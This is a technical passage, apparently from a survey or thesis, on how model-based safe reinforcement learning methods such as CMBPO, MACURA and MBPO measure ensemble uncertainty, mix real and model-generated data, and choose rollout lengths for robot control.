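$$D_{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_2)=\ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}-\frac12 .$$

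When the two means are one unit apart, the divergence is 0.5 if both standard deviations are 1, and 50 if both are 0.1. If one is 0.1 and the other is 1, the divergence is about 2.3 from the narrow prediction to the wide one and 97 in the other direction. CMBPO counts both directions, which average about 50 here.

Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, introduced MACURA, an algorithm that ends a rollout when disagreement reaches a threshold. An older measure compares each prediction with the mixture of all of them, but it has no closed formula, and MACURA needs a value for every model sample. It therefore uses the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two predictions with a Gaussian $\mathcal N_{ij}$ that lies between them:

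$$D_{GJS}(\mathcal N_i\,\|\,\mathcal N_j)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(\mathcal N_i\,\|\,\mathcal N_{ij})+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(\mathcal N_j\,\|\,\mathcal N_{ij}),$$

$$\Sigma_{ij}=\big(\tfrac12\Sigma_i^{-1}+\tfrac12\Sigma_j^{-1}\big)^{-1},\qquad \mu_{ij}=\Sigma_{ij}\big(\tfrac12\Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i+\tfrac12\Sigma_j^{-1}\mu_j\big).$$

The intermediate mean lies closer to the prediction with the smaller variance. MACURA averages the result over all pairs. Because the measure is symmetric, seven networks need 21 comparisons instead of CMBPO's 42. When two predictions have equal variances, the measure equals a quarter of the KL divergence, so the example gives 0.125 and 12.5.

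M2AC, which *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) introduced, keeps only the most certain share of its model samples at each step. Its one-versus-rest measure picks one network $e$ at random and merges the others into a single Gaussian:

$$u_{OvR}(s,a)=D_{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_e,\Sigma_e)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu_{-e},\Sigma_{-e})\big),$$

$$\mu_{-e}=\frac{1}{E-1}\sum_{f\ne e}\mu_f,\qquad \Sigma_{-e}=\frac{1}{E-1}\sum_{f\ne e}\big(\Sigma_f+\mu_f\mu_f^{\top}\big)-\mu_{-e}\mu_{-e}^{\top}.$$

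The merged variance includes the distances between the other networks' means as well as their predicted noise. With only two networks, one-versus-rest is an ordinary KL divergence. With seven it behaves quite differently, as two made-up cases with standard deviations of 0.1 show:

| Means of the seven predictions | Average pairwise KL | Geometric Jensen–Shannon | One-versus-rest |
|---|---|---|---|
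| Six at 0, one at 1 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 50 if the draw picks the outlier, otherwise about 1 |
| −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 467 | 117 | 2.6 to 4.4, depending on the draw |

When one network disagrees with the rest, the one-versus-rest score depends mostly on chance. When all seven disagree, the Gaussian merged from six of them is so wide that it also covers the seventh's prediction, so the score stays low, while both pairwise measures rise steeply.

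### Disagreement relative to predicted noise

The examples that gave 0.5 and 50 had the same distance between the means and differed only in the predicted noise. A gap of one unit is unremarkable if outcomes normally scatter by that much, but if they scatter by a tenth of a unit, at least one of the predictions must be badly wrong. Dividing by the noise also makes the measure independent of units, which is useful for a robot whose state combines angles, positions and velocities.

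*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a simpler measure, the average squared distance of the networks' means from their common mean. It leaves out predicted noise and depends on the units. Frauenknecht and colleagues tried a similar measure in MACURA on a simulated humanoid, as well as a total variance that includes aleatoric uncertainty. Both worked, but less well than the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence.

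The dependence on noise has a cost, because the predicted variance is itself a network output and can be wrong. Networks usually learn it by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one dimension and an observed change $\Delta s$ is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{(\Delta s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma .$$

This loss trains each network to predict a larger $\sigma$ where its errors are larger. It does not constrain $\sigma$ far from the data, where earlier work cited by Zanger and colleagues found erratic variances. If both networks' $\sigma$ happened to fall from 1 to 0.1 in an unfamiliar state, the disagreement score would rise a hundredfold even if their means did not change. An accidentally large $\sigma$ would hide a real difference between the means.

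CMBPO therefore replaces the likelihood with two squared errors:

$$\mathcal L=\|\mu-\Delta s\|^2+\|\sigma^2-\mathrm{SE}\|^2,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=(\Delta s-\mu)^2\ \text{in each dimension}.$$

The program treats SE as a fixed target in the second term, so that term adjusts the variance to match the error and not the other way round. In principle, both losses recover the true mean and variance of the outcome. But the new loss never divides by $\sigma^2$, so a small predicted variance cannot magnify an error during training. Zanger and colleagues found that it behaved more smoothly, although their ablation experiments test other parts of the algorithm.

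In a simulator without randomness, the variance that the networks learn can reflect only the remaining error of the mean. CMBPO's measure then compares the networks' disagreement with their usual error on familiar data. If every $\sigma$ halves during training, the measure quadruples unless the means also move closer together.

### Tests against the true error

Frauenknecht and colleagues compared disagreement with true error on a pendulum whose equations they knew. They trained an ensemble on ten runs of 170 steps, recorded under a fixed controller from the same starting position. The runs trace a spiral in the plane of angle and velocity. At each point of a grid covering the whole plane, the researchers calculated MACURA's measure and an upper bound on the total variation distance between true and predicted outcomes. Both were low along the spiral and rose away from it. With the same ensemble,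 the one-versus-rest measure was much noisier and gave low values near zero angle and zero velocity, where the error was high.

This result is encouraging, but it compares two heat maps for a system with two state dimensions. The humanoid test is better evidence about learning. When Frauenknecht and colleagues used one-versus-rest in MACURA, learning went well up to a return of about 7,000 and then diverged. They attribute this to the brittle uncertainty estimate, which fits the pendulum result, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Replacing one-versus-rest in M2AC with MACURA's measure made learning only slightly faster and steadier. The measure may matter less in M2AC because M2AC only ranks samples by uncertainty, whereas MACURA compares each value with a threshold.

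An uncertainty signal can rank a model's errors correctly without matching their size, and two tests of the same learned simulator produced different results for ranking and scale. The simulator, Robotic World Model, uses an ensemble of five output heads to predict the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that disagreement among the heads correlated with error, with an average coefficient of 0.66 one step ahead, the highest at any horizon. An earlier analysis had suggested that short-horizon disagreement was no better than chance at indicating error, but it used only four independent trajectories, and the finding disappeared with 20.

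*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports that the released model's predicted spread was far too small. One step ahead, the model's squared error was 174 times what the spread implied (95% interval 82 to 255), so a typical error was about 13 times the predicted spread. For ensembles trained for the audit with the same shared structure, the factor was 7.6.

The problem at longer horizons comes partly from how the released model generates a rollout. It feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every head, so even at step 100 the spread between the heads' predictions reflects only the latest step. When the audit fed each head its own predictions instead, coverage at 100 steps (the share of true outcomes inside the predicted band) rose from 4.6% to 33%. A calibrated Gaussian band of one standard deviation on either side should contain about 68%. CMBPO's networks also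 share an input at every step, because one randomly chosen network supplies the next state for all of them. Their per-step disagreement therefore does not measure accumulated error, which is a reason to sum it along the rollout, as CMBPO's cumulative uncertainty limit does.

Ranking errors by disagreement also fails when the agent moves far enough from its training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studied five models that predict learned features of future observations instead of physical states. In situations typical of the task policy, disagreement ranked the prediction errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.678, but on the study's environment-random data the correlation was only 0.027. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either moved away from the training data.

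This is the most worrying of these results for safe policy updates, because an update changes the policy's actions and therefore the states it reaches. The result suggests that a good correlation on familiar data is weak evidence that the correlation will hold in situations a large update could create. However, it comes from one family of models, so it does not show that CMBPO's ensemble would fail in the same way.

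### When the networks share a mistake

Disagreement can only detect the part of the error that differs between networks. If $y$ is the true outcome and $\bar\mu$ the average of the networks' means, then

$$\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}(\mu_i-y)^2=(\bar\mu-y)^2+\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The networks' average squared error is the sum of the squared error of their mean prediction, which they share, and their disagreement, which is the variance of their predictions. Suppose a robot slides 0.50 metres on a fast turn, while the networks predict 0.32 metres on average with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres. Disagreement then accounts for about 1% of the average squared error.

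*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) measured such a case outside reinforcement learning. It trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. Nine of them had errors between 2.45% and 2.50% on held-out simulations. A calibrated band of two standard deviations around the ensemble's average should contain about 95% of the true values. At one point on the beam in one test crash, the band contained only 5% of them, because the networks agreed closely on a wrong answer. In another test it contained 65% of them, and all ten networks drifted in the same direction late in the crash.

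Ensemble members that share structure are more likely to make the same errors. In the Robotic World Model, each of the five members shares 89% of its parameters and a single internal memory with the others, so their predictions can differ only through what each member does with that shared information. The audit also trained five fully independent models, which were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps but still far too confident. Networks trained separately can still make the same mistakes when they have the same design and similar data.

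Too little capacity has the same effect. If every network can represent only straight lines and the true relation is curved, more data brings them all closer to the same best line, so their disagreement shrinks towards zero while the error remains. In their 2026 position paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues rule this case out by assuming sufficient capacity. If the networks lack capacity, collecting more data cannot fix that, but it does make the ensemble look more reliable.

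Partial observability can also cause an error that every network in the ensemble shares. Suppose the robot cannot sense whether the floor is wet, and it slides 0.1 metres on a dry floor and 0.5 metres on a wet one. If both floors are equally common, each Gaussian network learns to predict a mean of 0.3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their disagreement is close to zero, although the robot never slides 0.3 metres. CMBPO is particularly vulnerable to this error because it uses only the mean prediction in its rollouts.

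Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, give each network a random input in addition to the state and action. During training, the network makes several predictions with different random inputs, and the program improves only the one closest to the observed outcome. Different random inputs can then stand for different outcomes, such as a short and a long slide. With $g_k(s,a,z)$ as network $k$'s prediction for random input $z$, the total variance separates into

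$$\sigma^2(s,a)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\mathbb E_z\,g_k(s,a,z)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_k\big[\mathrm{Var}_z\,g_k(s,a,z)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

WIMLE gives model samples less weight in training when this variance is high. It learned significantly better than an otherwise identical version with Gaussian networks on a task in which a simulated humanoid learns to run. After a brief warm-up, WIMLE's weights rose as data accumulated, while the Gaussian version's stayed almost flat. Aghabozorgi and colleagues take this as a sign that the Gaussian networks were poorly calibrated. It shows that their uncertainty hardly responded to new data, but tracking the weights over time does not test how well they correspond to the true error.

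CMBPO has a further weakness when state dimensions move together, because its networks predict a variance for each dimension but no correlations. Take two distance sensors whose readings each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Suppose two networks' predictions differ by one unit on each sensor. CMBPO's formula gives a KL divergence of 1 whether the differences are in the same direction or opposite directions. With the correlation included, the divergence would be about 0.5 for the same direction and 20 for opposite directions, since the readings almost never move that far apart. Zanger and colleagues report that CMBPO performed poorly in preliminary experiments on Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks. They attribute this to partial observability and strong correlations between state dimensions, and call it the method's main limitation.

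### Gaussian processes, dropout and other single models

A Gaussian process does compare new inputs with the training data. The designer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that specifies how strongly the outcomes of two inputs should be related. At a new input $x$, the remaining variance is

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k_x ,$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, $k_x$ those between $x$ and the training inputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. With the common kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$ and one noise-free observation at zero, the variance is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$. It grows with distance by construction, so it doesn't rely on networks happening to extrapolate differently.

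The variance relies on strong assumptions about the dynamics, which the designer makes by choosing the kernel. For a given kernel, the variance does not depend on the observed outcomes, so a surprising outcome does not raise it. If the designer sets the length scale $\ell$ too large, the variance will be too small in places the robot has never been. This kernel also assumes smooth dynamics, which suits a swinging pendulum better than a foot striking the ground.

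Exact Gaussian processes also need a lot of memory and computation. The size of $K$ grows with the square of the number of samples, and the computation needed to solve with it grows roughly with the cube. For the 300,000 real steps that MBPO used on Ant, $K$ would have 90 billion entries and take up about 720 gigabytes in double precision. Vuong and Tran consider Gaussian processes intractable for complex simulated robots, and Frauenknecht and colleagues also describe them in their position paper as scaling poorly with data. Approximations reduce these requirements but add assumptions of their own.

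Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with only one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this during prediction, so repeated runs on the same input give different answers, and their spread is used as the uncertainty estimate. Vuong and Tran mention that its inventors proposed it as a scalable approximation to a Gaussian process. It takes about as much training and storage as a single network, but each estimate requires several runs. An ensemble takes several times as much training and storage, and running its networks in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce total computation.

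The spread depends directly on the dropout rate, which is a design choice. The runs all use the same trained weights, so they can share errors too. Like an ensemble, dropout has no explicit check for unfamiliar inputs. In the crash study, the dropout network also had roughly twice the error of the best-trained ensemble members. The study concerns a car part, not a robot's dynamics, so it is only weak evidence for preferring ensembles in CMBPO.

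Another option is to check for unfamiliar inputs directly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, includes an autoencoder. This network compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on familiar data, it should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large reconstruction error serves as a warning. But a flexible autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, and then there is no warning. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* combined disagreement with a score for how well the training data supported an input. With equal weights, the combination ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

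### Correcting the scale

Recalibration corrects the size of an uncertainty estimate without changing its source. A calibration curve shows how often true outcomes fall inside predicted intervals. If 90% intervals contain only 60% of the outcomes, they are too narrow. *HopCast* (2025) adjusts one setting of its dynamics model until its uncertainty is calibrated on this curve, and compares the result with probabilistic ensembles inside a planning algorithm. For the Robotic World Model, the simplest correction would be to multiply the one-step spread by 13.

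This correction matters less for CMBPO than for a method that compares uncertainty with an absolute safety margin, because CMBPO sets its uncertainty limits from disagreement measured at the start of training. If every value were too small by the same factor, the limits would be too small by that factor as well, and its decisions would not change. However, the factor may drift as predicted variances shrink during training.

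Recalibration also requires real outcomes, which are available only for states the agent has visited. A scaling factor measured during slow walking may be wrong for running. If two predictions have the same disagreement but only one is correct, scaling both disagreements by the same factor cannot show which one.

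## How is the mix of real and model-generated data adjusted?

CMBPO limits the model error in the data used for each policy update. Retraining the dynamics model may not reduce that error enough, and a change of policy can take the robot to states missing from the model's training data. Zanger and colleagues therefore also adjust the mix of real and model-generated data. Real samples record what the environment actually did, so they count as having zero model uncertainty, and adding them lowers the average uncertainty of the data.

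### Setting the mixing ratio

Let $\bar u$ be the ensemble disagreement, measured with the pairwise KL divergence, averaged over the model samples that the current policy generates. If a share $\alpha$ of the batch is real, the average uncertainty of the whole batch is $(1-\alpha)\bar u$. CMBPO requires this to stay within a limit $d_m$, and the smallest mixing ratio that satisfies the limit is

$$\alpha=\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{d_m}{\bar u}\Big).$$

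It is hard to say in advance what value of $d_m$ suits a particular robot, so Zanger and colleagues derive it from a more intuitive number. They collect a small set of real samples with an untrained policy, train the model on them and measure the average disagreement $\bar u_0$ on that data. The designer then chooses an initial mixing ratio $\alpha_0$, which fixes the limit at

$$d_m=(1-\alpha_0)\,\bar u_0 .$$

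The initial ratio differs across the three tasks in the experiments. It is 0.4 on AntSafe, where a four-legged robot runs past walls it can knock over; 0.3 on HalfCheetahSafe, where a two-dimensional running robot must keep its distance from a moving object; and 0.2 on AntCircle, where the four-legged robot runs in a circle inside a safe corridor.

Suppose the initial uncertainty is 0.5 and the initial ratio 0.4, so that $d_m=0.6\times0.5=0.30$. With 3,000 real samples available for an update, the rule gives:

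| Average model uncertainty | Mixing ratio α | Model samples allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or less | 0 | no limit from this rule |
| 0.35 | 1/7 | 18,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 4,500 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 2,000 |
| 2.00 | 0.85 | about 530 |

The number of model samples per real sample is $d_m/(\bar u-d_m)$, which rises steeply as the uncertainty falls towards the limit. At an uncertainty of 0.31, the rule would allow 90,000 model samples, five times as many as at 0.35. A small error in the uncertainty estimate therefore has a large effect in this range, although the batch size (50,000 samples in CMBPO's settings) also restricts the number.

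The limit is set relative to the first model's uncertainty, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of safety. If the first model's uncertainty had been 2.0, the same initial ratio would give a limit of 1.2, and an uncertainty of 0.75 would then require no real samples instead of 60%. Measured disagreement can also rise because the networks' predicted variances shrink, even if their predicted means are no further apart. If this raised disagreement from 0.5 to 2.0, the mixing ratio would rise from 0.40 to 0.85.

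### What an average hides

Suppose 90% of the model samples have an uncertainty of 0.1 and the other 10% have an uncertainty of 3.0. The average is 0.39, so with a limit of 0.30 the mixing ratio is about 0.23. With 3,000 real samples, the batch contains 10,000 model samples, and 1,000 of those have an uncertainty ten times the limit. The mix would be the same if every model sample had an uncertainty of 0.39.

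Diluting such samples with real data is inefficient. Reducing them to 1% of the batch would require a mixing ratio of 0.9, which would allow only 333 model samples, 300 of them reliable. If the program instead removed the 1,000 uncertain samples, the average would fall to 0.1 and it could keep all 9,000 reliable ones without any real data. CMBPO discards some uncertain samples separately, by ending rollouts early.

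The uncertain samples are also likely to come from situations that the real data do not cover. If the robot has always walked slowly, the 3,000 real samples show slow walking, and the 1,000 uncertain ones may show fast turns. Mixing them lowers the batch's average uncertainty, but nearly all the data on fast turns still come from the model. A neural network trained on this batch to estimate future cost can learn accurate values for slow walking but wrong values for fast turns. If it underestimates the cost of fast turns, the new policy may choose them.

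### Real samples from older policies

A program can raise the mixing ratio by generating fewer model samples, which makes the batch smaller, or by adding real ones. New real samples require more runs on the robot. Stored samples require no new runs, but most of them come from earlier policies. Each records a correct outcome, but together they contain states and actions in the wrong proportions for the current policy. Suppose the current policy touches a wall on 12 of every 100 steps and an older, slower policy does so on 4. An equal mix of their samples gives an estimated cost of 8 for a 100-step run, which is below a limit of 10, while the current policy's true cost is 12. The uncertainty limit doesn't correct this error, because every real sample counts as certain.

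Branched rollouts have a milder form of the same problem. Their actions come from the current policy, but they start from states that past policies visited, and a short rollout cannot move far from its start. CMBPO reduces this error by favouring trajectories from similar past policies, which it weights by $\exp(-\beta\,\overline{D}_{KL})$. Zanger and colleagues call $\beta$ the temperature of this Boltzmann distribution, but it acts as an inverse temperature, so a higher value favours similar policies more strongly.

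The rule discounts a trajectory by how much the policy has changed since it was collected, not by its age. With the paper's setting of $\beta=2$, a trajectory from a policy at a divergence of 0.01 gets 98% of the weight of a current one, and at a divergence of 1 it gets 14%. CMBPO's target divergence is 0.01 per update, and for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the distance the policy has moved. Ten updates in the same direction would therefore produce a divergence of about 1, while ten that partly cancel out would produce much less.

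A large store of old trajectories can still outweigh this preference. With 10 trajectories from the current policy and 100 from policies at a divergence of 1, a uniform choice would start 91% of rollouts from the old trajectories, and the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=2$ would start 58% from them. Raising $\beta$ to 5 would reduce that to 6%, but nearly all rollouts would then start from the same 10 trajectories and cover fewer situations.

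### Fixed ratios and learned schedules

MBPO uses a fixed mixing ratio of 5%, or 19 model samples for each real one. This needs no uncertainty estimate, but the batch becomes less reliable whenever the model does. At the model uncertainties of 0.35 and 0.75 in the table, the batch's average uncertainty would be 0.33 and 0.71. The designer also has to find a good ratio by experiment. Zanger and colleagues searched for the best fixed ratios to compare with CMBPO and arrived at 5% on AntSafe and 3% on AntCircle, far below CMBPO's initial ratios.

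Lai, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ratio should rise during training. They analyse an algorithm that repeatedly estimates the value of states from sampled transitions. Each next state comes from the environment with probability $\alpha$ and from the model otherwise. Their bound on the gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible return includes two terms that depend on $\alpha$:

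$$\underbrace{O\!\left(\Big[\tfrac{\alpha|\mathcal A|}{N}\Big(\ln\tfrac{N}{\alpha|\mathcal A|}+\ln\tfrac{K}{\delta'}\Big)\Big]^{\frac{1}{2p}}\right)}_{\text{too few samples}}+\underbrace{O\!\left(\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\tfrac{\alpha\,\delta'}{8KN(1-\alpha)}\Big)\right)}_{\text{model error}}$$

Here $N$ is the expected number of real samples, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions, $K$ the number of rounds, $\delta'$ the probability that the bound fails, and $\sigma$ the typical size of the model's error. The exponent depends on $p$, which defines how the analysis averages errors over states. $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$.

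For a given number of real samples, a higher $\alpha$ means a smaller batch, so the first term rises. The second term falls, because fewer model samples give fewer chances of a large error. Lai and colleagues conclude that some value of $\alpha/N$ balances the two terms, so $\alpha$ should grow as real samples accumulate.

The bound is better evidence for the direction in which to adjust the ratio than for any particular schedule. Its model-error term changes little with the ratio. $\Phi^{-1}$ is 4.75 at $1-10^{-6}$ and 5.20 at $1-10^{-7}$, so a tenfold change inside the brackets changes the term by about a tenth. The argument also assumes that $\sigma$ is constant. If the model improves as data accumulate, its errors matter less and the best ratio falls.

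Lai and colleagues then built AutoMBPO, in which a second reinforcement learning agent adjusts MBPO's settings during training. At regular intervals, this controller receives inputs such as the number of real samples, the model's validation loss and the policy's recent return. It can multiply or divide the mixing ratio by a constant, decide whether to retrain the model, and change the number of policy updates. On some tasks, it can also change the rollout horizon. AutoMBPO clearly outperformed MBPO with its original settings on six simulated tasks, and the mixing ratio rose during training on all six. When the controller adjusted only the mixing ratio, much of the gain remained on almost all tasks.

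The reported learning curves don't include the many complete MBPO training runs needed to train the controller. This matters little in a simulator, but on a physical robot each of those runs could involve collisions.

As data accumulate and the model improves, AutoMBPO raises the share of real data, whereas CMBPO lowers it. This is partly because they use stored data differently. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm inside MBPO, can learn from transitions that any past policy collected, so its supply of useful real samples keeps growing. CPO, which CMBPO uses, estimates advantages for the current policy, so old samples become less useful as the policy changes. Unlike CMBPO, AutoMBPO also maximises return without a cost limit.

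Lai and colleagues describe an earlier method by Kalweit and Boedecker that also moves from model samples towards real ones. It sets the ratio by the uncertainty of the estimated returns, not of the dynamics model, so it uses model data most when the return estimates are most uncertain, which is usually early in training. Lai and colleagues find this puzzling, since the model may also be least accurate then. Relying on the model at that stage would be risky for a robot with a cost limit.

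### Weighting individual samples

The batch with 1,000 very uncertain samples would improve if those samples alone had less influence. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Reweight Imaginary Transitions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate network to give each model sample a weight between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the state, the action and the spread of the ensemble's predictions, together with the same information from earlier steps of the rollout. The program trains this network in three steps:

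1. It makes a trial update of the policy and value networks, using weighted model samples.
2. It measures the updated networks' loss on real samples.
3. It adjusts the weight network in the direction that would have made this loss smaller.

A model sample gets a low weight if learning from it makes the networks fit real data worse. This measures a sample's usefulness more directly than uncertainty does, because a rough prediction can help early on, when the value estimates are even worse, and a confident prediction can still be harmful.

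After 200,000 real steps, the method had a higher average return than the same algorithm without weights on five of six tasks. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, it averaged 4,962, compared with 2,674 without weights. The unweighted version did better on HalfCheetah, averaging 11,854 against 9,780. The largest gain, on a humanoid, is the least certain, because the weighted version's average of 11,756 had a standard deviation of 11,152. The method did better than MBPO on four tasks and worse on two.

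The method's weakness for safety is that it depends on the available real samples. If they contain no fast turns, the loss in step 2 gives little direct evidence about whether a simulated fast turn is correct, so the weight network has to generalise from slow turns.

### Batch size and sampling noise

Even a batch of perfectly accurate samples gives a noisy estimate of how to change the policy. CMBPO's rule can increase this noise by shrinking the batch. In the first example, the batch has 21,000 samples when the uncertainty is 0.35 and 5,000 when it is 0.75. If the samples were independent and equally variable, the smaller batch would have about twice the standard error. It would be less biased but give a noisier estimate, and the uncertainty limit covers only the bias.

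*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019), which builds on 2017 work by Papini and colleagues, addresses noise in policy gradient methods. These methods estimate the direction in which the return rises fastest and take a step that way. The paper derives a lower bound on the improvement from a step, given the step size and the number of trajectories used for the estimate. Its method maximises the guaranteed improvement per trajectory, because more trajectories always raise the total guaranteed improvement, and maximising that total would favour the largest possible batch. The resulting step size is constant, at half the value that would be best if the gradient were known exactly. The batch size varies during training and grows when the estimated gradient is small.

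The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent trajectories, so a gradient five times smaller needs about 25 times as many trajectories for the same relative precision. Gradients usually become small as a policy approaches its best performance, so the method needs more data late in training, when AutoMBPO also uses a larger share of real data. The method's guarantee, like those of Delgrange and colleagues, does not cover a cost limit.

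Model samples could easily enlarge a batch, but they reduce only the sampling noise. If the model predicts a contact probability of 0.08 when the truth is 0.15, a million model samples will give a very precise estimate of 0.08. A complete rule would have to limit both the model's bias and the sampling noise. CMBPO adapts the mix to an estimate of the bias, while the 2019 method adapts the batch size to the noise.

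### When model samples do harm

All these methods assume that a suitable amount of model data helps. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found tasks where it does not. They tested Dyna-style methods, which train a policy on both real and model-generated samples, on two sets of simulated robot tasks that use the same physics engine. MBPO learned faster than soft actor-critic on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, but on six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite it never improved on a random policy, while soft actor-critic learned.

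They then varied the share of model samples on two of the failed tasks, in which a hopping robot and a humanoid must learn to stand. Returns fell as the share rose, and on the humanoid task even a very small share reduced them severely. This is a problem for dilution, which relies on harm shrinking roughly in proportion to the share of model data. However, the experiments used soft actor-critic with 20 updates per real step, and CPO might be less sensitive to model data because its updates are smaller and constrained.

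Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs, and none gave consistent improvement. They also replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every model sample was correct. MBPO then learned on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested it still did not consistently beat soft actor-critic, so model error was not the only cause of its poor performance. Many updates per real step can also make the networks less able to learn from new data. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks helped MBPO on some tasks, but soft actor-critic with the same resets did better on most.

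Not all Dyna-style methods fail this way. DreamerV3, which learns from trajectories simulated in a compressed representation of the state, performs very well on the DeepMind Control Suite.

In a later paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) studied seven tasks on which MBPO failed and found two faults in how it trains its model. The first is that MBPO's networks predict the next state and the reward together, even though the two can differ greatly in scale. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1. If a velocity varies over a range of 10 and the reward over a range of 0.1, a 10% error in the velocity adds 1 to a squared-error loss, while predicting a reward of zero adds at most 0.01. Training therefore does little to correct errors in the reward. On the humanoid standing task, the networks predicted rewards close to zero, and since 95% of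 the training data came from the model, the value estimates collapsed too.

The second fault was that the networks predicted the change in state instead of the next state. Predicting the change usually makes learning easier because most quantities change little in one step, but on the standing humanoid it produced very large predicted variances and unreliable samples.

The repair, called Fixing That Free Lunch (FTFL), rescales the state and reward targets separately and predicts the next state directly. Either change alone left returns low, but with both, MBPO outperformed soft actor-critic on five of the seven tasks and kept its good results on the Gym tasks.

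Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested M2AC and MACURA, which use ensemble disagreement to reject model samples, on the standing humanoid task. Neither improved on a random policy until the researchers applied FTFL to its model, so filtering by uncertainty was not a substitute for FTFL. The result comes from one task, with one-step rollouts and little tuning, but it shows that a method can select samples carefully and still learn nothing if its model has a systematic fault.

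The researchers did not test CMBPO, which shares some of these features. Its networks predict the change in state and learn the reward with the same squared-error loss, which is sensitive to differences in scale unless the program rescales its targets. CMBPO's uncertainty measure compares only predicted next states, so seven networks that all predicted a reward of zero would not raise the mixing ratio. Costs are less exposed because CMBPO calculates them from states and actions with a known formula instead of learning them, although the predicted states can still be wrong.

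FTFL failed on the two hopping-robot tasks. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the robot's touch sensors from its observations, FTFL matched soft actor-critic at standing but not at hopping. They attribute the difficulty to sudden jumps in contact force, which a single Gaussian prediction represents poorly. CMBPO also predicts single Gaussians, and when a robot must avoid collisions, the cost function often penalises sudden contact.

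## How does uncertainty set the length of a rollout?

The mixing ratio sets how much model data goes into a policy update, but the quality of that data depends partly on rollout length. Model errors accumulate from step to step, so a long rollout can end in states that the robot would never reach. Short rollouts contain less error, but they stay close to states that older policies visited and show only the beginning of what the current policy would do.

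The program has to estimate the rest. After $k$ steps, it adds the output of a value network, which estimates the discounted cost from the last state onwards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t c_t+\gamma^k V_c(s_k).$$

If every step had the same cost and $\gamma$ were 0.97, the value network would supply 86% of this total after 5 steps and 47% after 25. The network learns partly from its own estimates for later states (bootstrapping), so its errors can feed back into its training and grow. Zanger and colleagues see a dilemma for any fixed horizon, because short rollouts limit model error but make the value estimates less stable, especially where sudden contact is possible, as in AntSafe.

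In CMBPO, rollout length matters more for rewards than for costs. Its advantage estimates sum the temporal-difference errors along a rollout, and each further step multiplies an error's weight by $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 0.95 for rewards and 0.5 for costs. An error five steps ahead therefore has 74% of the weight of an immediate one for rewards, but only 3% for costs, so the cost estimates depend heavily on the value network even when rollouts are long.

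### MBPO's schedule

Janner and colleagues chose MBPO's horizons by hand, but they also derived a bound that describes the trade-off. It limits how far a policy's return in the environment can fall below the return estimated from $k$-step branched rollouts. After some simplification, the largest possible shortfall is

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_D}{1-\gamma}+k\,\varepsilon_m\right].$$

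Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\varepsilon_D$ is the distance between the current policy and the policies that collected the stored data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error under the current policy. The first term in the brackets comes from starting rollouts at old states, and it shrinks as the rollout gets longer. The second is accumulated model error, which grows with every step.

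Adding one step to a $k$-step rollout removes $\gamma^k\varepsilon_D$ from the brackets and adds $\varepsilon_m$, so a longer rollout improves the bound while $\gamma^k\varepsilon_D>\varepsilon_m$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_D=0.10$, the best rollout length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05 and 23 steps for 0.08. If the model error is 0.10 or more, the best length is zero, which means not using the model.

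The bound shows which way to adjust the rollout length, but it is too loose to be a useful guarantee. In the 69-step case with rewards between 0 and 1, it allows a shortfall of up to 1,690, while the highest possible return is 100. An earlier version also included a term for the change of policy at every model step, and it was always smallest at a horizon of zero. Janner and colleagues derived the version above after measuring how model error grows as the policy moves away from the model's training data.

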